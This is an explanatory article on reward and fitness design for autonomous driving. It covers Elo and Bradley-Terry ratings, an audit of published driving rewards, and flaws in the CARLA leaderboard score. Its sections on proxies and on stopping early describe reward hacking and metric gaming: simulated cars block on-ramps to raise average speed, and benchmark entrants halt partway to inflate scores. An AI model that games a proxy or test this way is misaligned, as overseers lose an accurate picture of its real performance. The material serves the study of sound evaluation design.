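# Automated fitness metrics and human comparisons for open-ended tasks such as autonomous driving

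## Reward, fitness and human comparison

A fitness metric is a function that scores how well a trained system does its task as a single number. The term comes from evolutionary computing, and researchers also use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The metric is easy to write for a task like chess, where a program wins, draws or loses. It is harder to write for driving, because a good drive is safe, lawful, reasonably quick and comfortable, and there is no agreed formula for weighing these qualities against each other. Some researchers write a metric anyway, from what a simulator or a car's sensors can measure. Others show people pairs of recorded drives, ask which is better, and compute a number from the answers.

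### One car, two scores

In a hypothetical task, a simulated car has to drive two kilometres across a small town, from a depot to a station. Ten times a second, its software reads the camera and the speedometer and sets the steering and the throttle. The rule that links what the car senses to what it does is its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. A *rollout* (many papers write "trajectory") is one recorded run of that policy, from the depot to wherever the run ends. Traffic differs from run to run, so evaluating a policy fairly requires averaging over several rollouts.

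A *reward function* scores each step. For example, a designer might award 1 point for every metre gained towards the station and deduct 500 for a collision. During training, the learning algorithm adds up these points and adjusts the network so that later runs score higher. A *fitness function* scores the finished policy from its rollouts, and the designer uses that score to judge whether the training worked.

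Reward and fitness can be mathematically equivalent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) write G(τ) for the score of a rollout τ, and J(π) for the average of G over the rollouts of a policy π. If G is the sum of the step-by-step rewards, then maximising reward is the same as maximising fitness. The usual reason for keeping them separate is that an algorithm has to be able to learn from the reward. Suppose the fitness of the town car is 1 if it reaches the station unharmed and 0 otherwise. An untrained network steers almost at random and never arrives, so every run scores 0 and the algorithm cannot tell which actions were better. Awarding points per metre gives it feedback from the first second.

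The distinction goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which showed in a toy world that the best reward can differ considerably from the fitness it serves. An artificial creature lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step at which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions and measured how much fitness the creature accumulated under each. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalised thirst, which the fitness function did not count. The penalty had to be small, because when quenching thirst was too rewarding, the creature kept its thirst quenched but did not eat often enough.

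The designer's task therefore has a precise form, which the literature calls the *reward design problem*. It has four ingredients:

- M, the world model: the possible states, the possible actions, and how each action changes the state.
- ℛ, the set of reward functions that the designer is willing to consider.
- π(R), the policy that comes out of training in M on a particular reward function R.
- F, the fitness function, which turns a rollout θ into a number.

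The problem is then to find the R in ℛ for which

E[F(θ)], with θ a rollout of π(R),

is as large as possible. E stands for the average over all the rollouts that the policy might produce. This is the version that Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, use for a method in which a language model writes reward functions and people judge the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for methods that automate this search, has essentially the same formula.

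In the town example, suppose that ℛ contains only two reward functions. One is the rule above, which gives points for metres driven and deducts points for collisions. The other adds a small penalty for every abrupt movement of the wheel or the pedals. The designer trains a policy on each, Quick on the first and Smooth on the second. Quick reaches the station in four minutes but brakes hard at every crossing, while Smooth takes five minutes and never jolts anyone. Neither hits anything. If F only checks for a safe arrival, the two policies tie, and if F measures travel time, Quick scores higher. Most passengers would presumably prefer Smooth, and a designer who agrees with them needs an F that scores Smooth higher.

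F does not have to be a formula, though. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) defines F for its own reward-writing system as something the designer can only query, by submitting a policy and getting back a score. A person who watches the drive could provide that score, if their verdict can be turned into a number.

### Tasks without a test

A task is "open-ended" here if a program can't run a single test to determine success. Chess has such a test, because the rules determine who has won. Opening a door has one too. In the simulated version that Hazra and colleagues use, a robot hand succeeds once the hinge has turned past 1.35 radians (about 77 degrees). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that has to lift a cube and hold it at a set height for two seconds. Fitness is the share of attempts that succeed, so eight successful holds in ten attempts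 give F = 0.8. On the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks in Ma and colleagues' experiments, fitness was also a yes-or-no check for success.

Parts of a drive are just as easy to test. A program can check whether the town car arrived, touched anything or broke the speed limit. But it lacks a rule for combining these results with everything else that counts into the one number that F has to return. Knox and colleagues give a long list of what counts, from wear on the vehicle to the interests of cyclists. Hazra and colleagues trace the difficulty to Polanyi's paradox, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. For example, an experienced passenger can recognise badly judged overtaking without being able to state the general rule it broke.

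People do not always agree on such things either. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched clips of simulated robots and rated each one separately for task completion and naturalness. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Two raters from the same team are too few to support a general claim, but the gap is what one would expect if completion is fairly definite and naturalness depends partly on the rater. The raters had little disagreement when the behaviour was bad enough. On a set of humanoid tasks, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were at the very bottom of the scale.

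### Proxies and Goodhart's law

When designers cannot measure what they want, they measure something near it, called a *proxy*. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour. In its traffic simulation, the true goal was a short total commute for all vehicles, and the proxy was average speed, which is higher among ordinary drivers when traffic flows well. The correlation broke when autonomous cars learned to maximise average speed by blocking the on-ramps of a highway. Cars on the ramp stood still while traffic on the main road moved freely, so average speed rose, but commutes were worse than under typical human driving.

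Goodhart's law states that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) traces it to work by Goodhart in 1975. Learning algorithms are especially vulnerable to this problem because they can exploit even small flaws in a reward, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that, in a wide range of environments, optimising a proxy reward improves behaviour up to some threshold and then makes it worse. The proxy score keeps rising after that threshold, so a designer who looks only at the proxy will not see the decline.

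A fitness function has the same problem. Training fifty policies and keeping the one with the highest F optimises F, though less intensively than a learning algorithm optimises reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example from the hand-written scores that come with two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two controllers that the researchers scripted by hand scored about as well, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking on the spot, so selecting for a high score would not reliably favour natural movement.

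### From choices to numbers

Knox and colleagues observe that people struggle to score rollouts consistently but can sometimes easily say which of two is better. For example, it is much easier to say whether one would rather ride in Smooth or in Quick than to give Smooth a mark out of ten. Hazra and colleagues add that comparisons are also more practical, because raters who choose between two videos don't need a scale that they must keep readjusting as the policies improve.

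The standard way of turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each policy i gets a positive strength βᵢ, and the probability that a person prefers policy i to policy j is

P(i beats j) = βᵢ / (βᵢ + βⱼ).

If Smooth has strength 3 and Quick has strength 1, people should choose Smooth three times in four. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both strengths leaves this probability unchanged. Analysts usually work with the logarithms of the strengths, called ratings. The win probability then depends on the difference between two ratings and follows the S-shaped logistic curve. To estimate the strengths from a record of choices, analysts find the values that maximize the sum of the log probabilities that the formula gives to those choices.

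The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, puts the same idea on a different scale. If two policies have ratings A and B, the expected score of the first is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. Elo himself used a normal curve in place of the logistic one, but today, according to *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021), users practically always pair his algorithm with the Bradley-Terry model. After each comparison the first policy's rating changes by the rule

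new A = A + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The bracket is the result minus what the ratings had predicted, so an upset moves the ratings a long way and an expected win hardly moves them. K sets the size of the step.

Hazra and colleagues start every policy at 1500 and set K to 32. If one person watches Quick and Smooth and chooses Smooth, E is 0.5 because the ratings are equal, so Smooth rises to 1500 + 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 1516 and Quick falls to 1484. If a second person then watches both and chooses Quick, Smooth's expected score is about 0.55, so it loses 17.5 points and falls to 1498.5, while Quick rises to 1501.5. Each policy has won once, but Quick is three points ahead because its win came second.

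This dependence on order is a defect of the Elo method itself. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) describes the Elo update as stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry model. Each result moves the ratings one small step towards a better fit, and the algorithm never returns to earlier results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends a Bradley-Terry fit whenever the full record of comparisons is available. Such a fit uses all the results at once and would rate Quick and Smooth equally. The difference may not matter much with many comparisons and a modest K, but with only a few dozen comparisons it could decide which policy ranks first.

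Both calculations give each policy a single rating, so neither can represent preferences that form a cycle. For example, people might prefer Smooth to Quick, Quick to a third, very timid policy, and the timid policy to Smooth. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) collects evidence that real data can depart from the Bradley-Terry model, including a set of matches among some 200 chess programs that the model fitted poorly. It also cites older criticism of such models as accounts of human preference.

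The ratings are also relative. A policy that crashes can still reach 1600 if the policies it beats all crash too. Hazra and colleagues therefore compare ratings between two methods only when people have judged the policies of one directly against those of the other. A fitness formula doesn't have this restriction, because anyone can apply it to a new policy without rerunning the old ones or paying human evaluators.

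That makes a written metric the better tool wherever a sound one exists, although Hazra and colleagues object that anyone who can write a good F could perhaps have written a good reward just as easily. For driving and similar tasks, the questions are whether anyone can write a metric that still identifies good driving once designers start to optimise for it and, if not, whether people's choices between two drives are good enough to replace it.

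## Published driving rewards checked against human judgment

One way to find out whether people can write a sound score for driving is to check existing scores, as Knox and colleagues did for 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, published from 2017 to 2020. They included every such paper they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected venues devoted to driving. They studied ten of the papers closely and needed help from the papers' authors, because only one of the ten fully described its reward function and related settings. Most of the functions they could test failed simple checks against human judgment.

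The audit covers reward functions from research published in that period, so it provides little evidence about the software in today's commercial robotaxis. It does not cover fitness functions, but anyone who writes one for driving faces most of the same difficulties.

### Why a driving score is hard to write

The designer first has to list everything that counts. Researchers call these factors *attributes*, and Knox and colleagues name eight: progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone and everything outside the car. The designer then has to quantify each attribute and combine the results into one number.

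Progress is hard to measure well, even though it looks like the easiest of the eight. An obvious measure is the share of the route covered, which reaches 1 on a completed trip. By this measure, a taxi service that always stops exactly halfway has the same average, 0.5, as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, as presumably would most commuters. Counting only completed trips would fix this example, but it would treat all other drop-off points as equally worthless, even those a short walk from the destination, which a passenger may not mind. The value of arriving also depends on what the passenger wants to do there. Someone going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or just a snack, and the car is unlikely to have that information.

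Other attributes have units that do not convert into each other. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison. A passenger's fear has no natural unit. When a driver brakes safely but late, the passenger briefly doubts that the driver has seen the obstacle, and that doubt does not appear in a collision count. Designers could ask passengers for ratings, but self-reports are biased and a survey after every ride would be a nuisance.

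Designers usually multiply each attribute by a weight and add up the results. Nobody has a principled way to choose the weights, partly because passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators and local residents want different things, and their values and driving customs vary by region. Knox and colleagues conclude that an ideal design might need many reward functions, or a single one that takes the place and the people involved as inputs.

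One proposal is to use money as a common unit. The score of a drive would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects, and no weights would be necessary. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60, which a designer can compare directly with the price of fuel. Every other outcome would need a price too, including a frightened passenger and a ride that ends halfway. Asking people what they would pay to avoid these outcomes might supply one. But two people who disagree about the weight of comfort will probably also disagree about its price, so the proposal makes the trade-offs easier to see but doesn't resolve them.

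Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects. In their experience, designers train a policy, watch it drive, and consider what in the function might have caused any bad behaviour. Knox and colleagues therefore devised eight checks, most of which don't require training a policy.

### A crash against a parked car

People find it hard to score drives consistently, but some comparisons are easy. Knox and colleagues chose one on which they expected everyone to agree. A car that never leaves its parking space should score higher than one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination.

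Nine of the ten reward functions allowed an estimate of both scores. In the tenth task, collisions appeared impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It awards 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It deducts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane, and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. A car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes in the opposite lane 500 metres into a one-kilometre route scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points, while a parked car scores 0.

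The table gives the estimated totals for six of the nine functions. Only the last two pass the test.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, with imitation of human drivers | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
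| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

These totals depend on assumptions about speed and route length, though Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. Their appendix lists −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only the second value fits the rest of their calculation.

The failures occur mainly because collisions hardly affect the total reward. In six of the seven failing functions, a trip that crashes halfway earns more than 90% of what half a safe trip would earn. The designers rewarded distance or speed at every step and gave crashes a small penalty, so the points from a few hundred metres of driving outweigh the penalty.

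The trained cars did not necessarily aim for collisions. All nine functions score a safe arrival highest, so a policy that can arrive safely gains nothing by crashing. The wrong ranking matters when the car cannot arrive safely. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the car loses points for each second it waits, the loss can eventually exceed the collision penalty, so driving into the obstacle scores better. Even the intersection function, which passes the test, has this problem. It deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so a 200-second wait loses as many points as a crash. The original task avoided the problem by limiting each run to 20 seconds when the car's view of the intersection was clear and 60 seconds when it was blocked.

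Abouelazm and colleagues also found that many later reward functions still use a flat collision penalty, which penalizes a scrape at walking pace as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Their review isn't fully independent evidence, since it relies on Knox and colleagues' audit for much of its account of why reward design is difficult. But it suggests that the weaknesses persisted after the papers the audit examined.

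### How much risk a score allows

A reward function can score staying parked above a trip that is certain to end in a crash and still reward reckless driving. Every trip carries some risk, so a designer also needs to know how high the risk can get before the function scores driving below staying parked. Knox and colleagues calculate this threshold from the same three totals.

Write G(parked), G(arrive) and G(crash) for the scores of the three drives, and let p be the probability that a trip ends in safe arrival. Driving and parking have the same expected score when

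G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash)).

This value is the *indifference point*. A policy that arrives safely more often than p scores better than a parked car, and one that arrives less often scores worse.

The threshold is easier to judge as a distance. At the indifference point there are p / (1 − p) safe trips for every crash. Each crash also comes with half a trip, because the car drove halfway before it crashed. The distance per crash is therefore

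D = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

Suppose that a parked car scores 0, a safe arrival 100 and a crash −900, and that a trip is 10 km long. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of a safe arrival is p = 900 / 1,000 = 0.9, or nine safe trips for every crash. If the crash happens halfway through a trip on average, the car covers 9.5 trip lengths, or 95 km, per crash. This function therefore scores a car that crashes every 100 km above a parked car, even though the penalty for a crash is nine times the reward for a safe arrival.

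The same formula gives the crash score needed for a stricter standard. If a city wants driving to score above parking only when the car crashes less than once in 500,000 km, the crash score has to offset the points earned over that distance. The distance is 50,000 trips, which means 49,999.5 safe trips for each crash. Each safe trip earns 100 points, so the crash has to score −4,999,950, or about −5 million.

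No published function in the audit came close to this. The seven that failed the parked-car test have no threshold, since even a car that crashes on every trip outscores a parked one. The intersection function has a threshold of 0.11 km per crash, and the crowd function, the strictest of the nine, has a threshold of 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compare these numbers with US records of police-reported collisions. They estimate that a driver aged 16 or 17 who is over the legal alcohol limit crashes about 37 times as often as a sober driver of that age. Under the crowd function, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk driver would still outscore a parked one.

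Some of these comparisons are somewhat unfair. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, where, as Knox and colleagues point out, real-world safety standards do not apply. Measuring crashes per kilometre is also unfair to the crowd and intersection tasks, because their trips are only about 40 and 20 metres long and cover only the difficult part of a drive. But the thresholds are still too high when counted per trip, at about one crash in 26 trips for the crowd task and one in six for the intersection task.

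One practical argument for small penalties is that a beginner policy crashes often. If the crash penalty is very large, the learning algorithm will correctly find that the car should not move, and it will then gather no more experience. With a crash at −5 million, a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages about −500,000 points per trip, against 0 for staying parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that it is a training problem that designers should not solve by misstating the goal. Designers could instead start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or fix the true penalty in advance, begin training with a smaller one, and raise it as the car improves. A fitness function does not need the smaller penalty, because nothing has to learn from it step by step.

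### Rewards for driving habits

Standard textbooks advise designers to reward the outcomes they want, not the methods they expect to work. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 audited papers went against this advice by including *reward shaping*, which is extra reward for behaviour that the designer thinks will lead to good results. They found two more cases arguable. Some of the reward functions rewarded overtaking, or penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead, or having the turn signal on.

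These habits are usually reasonable, but a good driver sometimes breaks them. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The racing-game paper reports a similar effect in its own cars, which kept to the middle of the track because the reward favored it, and so missed the fastest line.

Genuine attributes can also conflict, since rewarding a car for saving fuel may discourage it from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that a correct weight on fuel would be far too small to matter in an emergency. When a car trades one genuine attribute for another at the right weights, the drive as a whole improves. But nobody values being in the exact middle of the lane for its own sake, so anything the car gives up to stay there makes the drive worse.

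There is a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a simulated car's potential rises as it gets closer to the station. Driving towards the station then earns extra points, and driving away loses them. Over an endless run, every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This sum is the same for every run that starts in the same state, so the shaping cannot change which of them scores higher. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for policies whose outcomes involve chance in *Towards Improving Reward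 Design in RL*.

Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none of those eight separated the extra rewards from the true ones or discussed a guarantee of this kind. This omission can cause problems even when the extra reward is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple world with a valuable final goal and an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards it. The paper shows that if the intermediate state carries even a small reward of its own, the best-scoring policy can be to stay there forever. In its example, staying gives a twentieth of the final reward on average. Reaching the goal gives the full reward once, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in a state with no reward before it can try again.

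### What an omitted attribute costs

In the 2023 journal version of the audit, Knox and colleagues also judged that each of the ten closely studied functions lacked at least one of the eight attributes, though they call this judgment highly subjective. Time, collisions and progress appeared most often. Abouelazm and colleagues later counted nine publications that left out comfort. They also found no comfort standard that a designer could adopt, since the existing industry standard measures how much a ride vibrates the passenger's spine.

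Leaving an attribute out of a reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions the resulting loss has no limit, even if the car improves on everything else.

In this model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and would like more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a machine a score that counts only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the machine maximizes that score. If the process settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to increase a counted one, so the process would not have settled.

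That result alone doesn't show that the person is worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two conditions that together rule this out. The first is, roughly, that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when adding more of any attribute brings less and less value for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the score can fall far enough to do serious harm. When both hold, optimising the incomplete score eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level.

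One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes they score.

For driving, the second condition suggests that some omissions are much worse than others. A ride can only get so uncomfortable before other parts of the score, such as collisions, reflect the problem, but danger to people outside the car can get much worse. The theorem also covers only optimisation carried to its limit, not how soon the harm begins. A designer who picks the best of a few trained policies may stop long before then.

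Adding the missing attribute is the obvious fix, but it can cause double counting. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count the same dented door, and a designer who wants to separate them has to decide which part of the damage each one covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two other remedies. The first is to have the machine leave the uncounted attributes exactly as they were, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is difficult when those attributes are numerous and partly unknown. The second is for a person to watch and keep changing the score so that it counts the attributes that matter most at each moment. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the machine moves slowly compared with the person's reactions and doesn't waste resources.

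### Tuning by trial and error

Designers of driving rewards already revise their functions repeatedly, though not in the way this theory recommends. Eight of the teams behind the closely studied papers described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had written a weighted sum, trained a car on it, looked at the result, and adjusted the weights or attributes until the car drove acceptably.

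Knox and colleagues consider adjusting a reward function legitimate in two cases. Designers can tune shaping rewards if they keep them separate from the true reward, and they can revise the true reward if the car's behaviour shows that their original idea of good driving was incomplete. It is risky to change the true reward just because one algorithm learns the new version more easily. The weights may then suit only that algorithm and that length of training, making comparisons with other algorithms unfair.

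In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward functions that work well with one setting of a learning algorithm also work well with another. They used a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid world from Singh and colleagues, in which fitness is the number of time steps without hunger. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions, ranked the functions by the fitness they produced, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with agreement ranging from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order.

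The results were similar when Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 functions that people had written. With one function, the agent spent a total of 232,055 time steps without hunger during training under one algorithm, and 107 under another. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, and random variation between runs would by itself make two rankings look less alike. But when they repeated the most extreme cases many more times, the differences remained.

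The researchers also watched 30 people who each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid world, with a cash bonus for the best results. The researchers call them experts, although seven were advanced undergraduates and most of the rest were graduate students. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a function that did not encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the policy that maximised the reward did not maximise fitness. Most of the functions worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart. Twenty-two people had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried another function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

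Recordings of what participants said as they worked suggest a reason for the failures. About 83% of them chose their numbers by asking how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Under this function, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. This is the same error as rewarding a means as though it were an end. 97% of the participants added shaping, which was unnecessary because every available algorithm could have learned directly from the fitness measure.

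One small grid world cannot show how often such errors occur in driving research. But a survey by Booth and colleagues suggests that designing rewards by trial and error is common, since 92% of 24 experienced practitioners said they had designed their latest reward function that way. Booth and colleagues could tell which rewards were wrong in the grid world because they knew the correct fitness function, which is not known for driving.

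### Scoring a reward function by its agreement with people

A designer who lacks a correct fitness function can still ask people to rank some drives and then check how closely a reward function reproduces the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues quantify this with the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. It extends the parked-car test, which gives a pass or fail on a single comparison, by measuring the degree of agreement across many comparisons.

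The calculation takes every pair that the person has compared and sorts the pairs into groups:

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order.
- Q is the number that they put in opposite orders.
- X is the number that only the reward function ties.
- Y is the number that only the person ties.

The coefficient is then

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

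Booth and colleagues compared their rankings using Kendall's tau-b, which equals 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the idea with a safe arrival worth 10 points, a parked car worth 0, a crash worth −50, and a gamble with a 90% chance of safe arrival and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car. If a person would rather stay parked than take the gamble, but otherwise agrees with the function, then five of the six pairs formed by the four options match and one does not, so σ = (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The reward function from the CARLA paper ranks both the gamble and the crash above the parked car, so two pairs do not match and σ is about 0.33.

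The designer gets this score without training a policy, which saves a lot of computing and removes the temptation to tune the reward to one algorithm. The coefficient also stays the same if the designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds potential-based shaping, as it should, because neither changes which behaviour is better.

Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between reward functions with and without access to the coefficient, again in the hungry-and-thirsty world. With it, the practitioners picked functions that produced good policies 41% more often and reported less mental effort, and 82% preferred having it. The differences were statistically significant, but the group was small and the task was far simpler than driving.

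The coefficient depends only on the comparisons used to compute it. Suppose again that a trip is 10 km, a parked car scores 0 and a safe arrival 100, and take two functions that score a crash at −1,000 and −5 million. Both rank the four options as the cautious person does, so both get a coefficient of 1. But driving scores as well as staying parked at one crash every 105 km under the first function, and at one every 500,000 km or so under the second. To tell the functions apart, someone would have to compare a parked car with a gamble whose chance of a crash is between one in eleven and one in 50,000. Near the safer end of that range, a person watching recorded drives would almost never see a crash.

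## Scores used by driving simulators and planning benchmarks

Knox and colleagues audited rewards that individual teams wrote for their own experiments. Driving researchers also share a few scores for comparing finished systems, and these are fitness functions in the full sense. Three of the best known come from the CARLA simulator and two benchmarks that use recordings of real city driving, nuPlan and NAVSIM. Researchers have found serious flaws in all three scores, sometimes with a little algebra and sometimes by testing a very simple system that scored far too well, and have since fixed several of them.

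### The CARLA driving score

The CARLA leaderboard is a public competition in which each entrant's software drives a simulated car along set routes through cities, suburbs and countryside. On the way it has to merge, cross junctions, give way to ambulances and cope with pedestrians. The score for one route is

driving score = R × P,

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. The leaderboard averages this product over all routes. Under the current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

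P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ counts the infractions of type j and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. Until March 2025 the leaderboard used a different formula, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* still records. Each infraction then multiplied P by a fixed factor.

| Infraction | Current coefficient (added) | Earlier factor (multiplied) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 |
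| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Getting stuck in a scenario for four minutes | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | 0.40 at most | 0.70 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A first infraction lowers the score by nearly the same amount under both formulas; hitting one pedestrian, for example, halves it. Later infractions lower the score less under the current formula. Two collisions with vehicles leave 42% of the score, compared with 36% under the earlier formula.

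The table does not include comfort. Quick and Smooth, the two cars from the town example, would both score 100, though Smooth would score lower if it drove too far below the speed of surrounding traffic. The score also fails the parked-car test. A car that never moves gets 0, the lowest possible score, while one that hits another vehicle halfway along the route gets 50 / 1.7, or about 29. This matters little in a competition, where every entrant is trying to finish, but it means the score can't be used to judge whether a system is safe enough to be on the road.

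### Stopping early

The earlier formula had a worse problem, which was that it could rank a car that stopped early above one that finished the route. A car that completed the route but hit two vehicles and ran a red light scored 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 25.2. A car that drove the first 30% without fault and then stopped for good scored 30. Under the current formula, the first car scores 100 / (1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 35.7 and ranks above the second.

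A single car could also raise its own score by stopping. Suppose it commits infractions at a steady rate, and let a be the value that P would reach by the end of the route. After a fraction x of the route, its score under the earlier formula was roughly

100 × x × aˣ.

The factor x grows linearly while aˣ shrinks exponentially, so the product peaks at x = −1 / ln a. This peak comes before the end of the route whenever a is below 1/e, or about 0.37. A car that would have lost more than about 63% of its points by finishing the route therefore scored higher by stopping partway.

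Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, made this calculation for their own system. They estimated that each kilometre driven multiplied the system's penalty factor by 0.43, which put the best stopping point on a 10.3 km route at 1.18 km. In tests on 20 long routes, stopping early reduced the distance completed from 69% to 11% but raised the score from 0.96 to 5.10 out of 100.

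Entrants in the 2024 competition stopped early to improve their scores. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that won the track for cars without a detailed map. After a set distance, the car stopped once its wheels were nearly straight, so that it would not block a junction. Its official score was 3.93 with a limit of 1,300 metres, 4.49 with 1,800, 6.87 with 2,100 and 6.35 with 2,400. The last two are too close to rank, because three submissions of the 2,100-metre version scored between 5.3 and 6.8. The winning entry completed 18% of the average route. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer from similarly low completion rates that every good entrant stopped early in some form, although a car that gets stuck would also have a low rate.

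CARLA changed the formula in March 2025, explaining that participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the score is now 100x / (1 + kx), where x is the fraction of the route completed and k is the weighted number of infractions that the car would commit over the whole route. The score always rises with x, but the gain from driving farther can be small. A poor driver with k = 10 gets 8.3 points for half the route and 9.1 for all of it.

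Stopping early can still raise the score when some parts of a route are more dangerous than others. A car that has driven 90% of a route without fault, and would hit a pedestrian at the next junction, scores 90 if it stops and 50 if it finishes. In that case stopping is also the right thing to do. To gain from stopping in other cases, an entrant would need to know where the hard parts are, and the test routes are secret.

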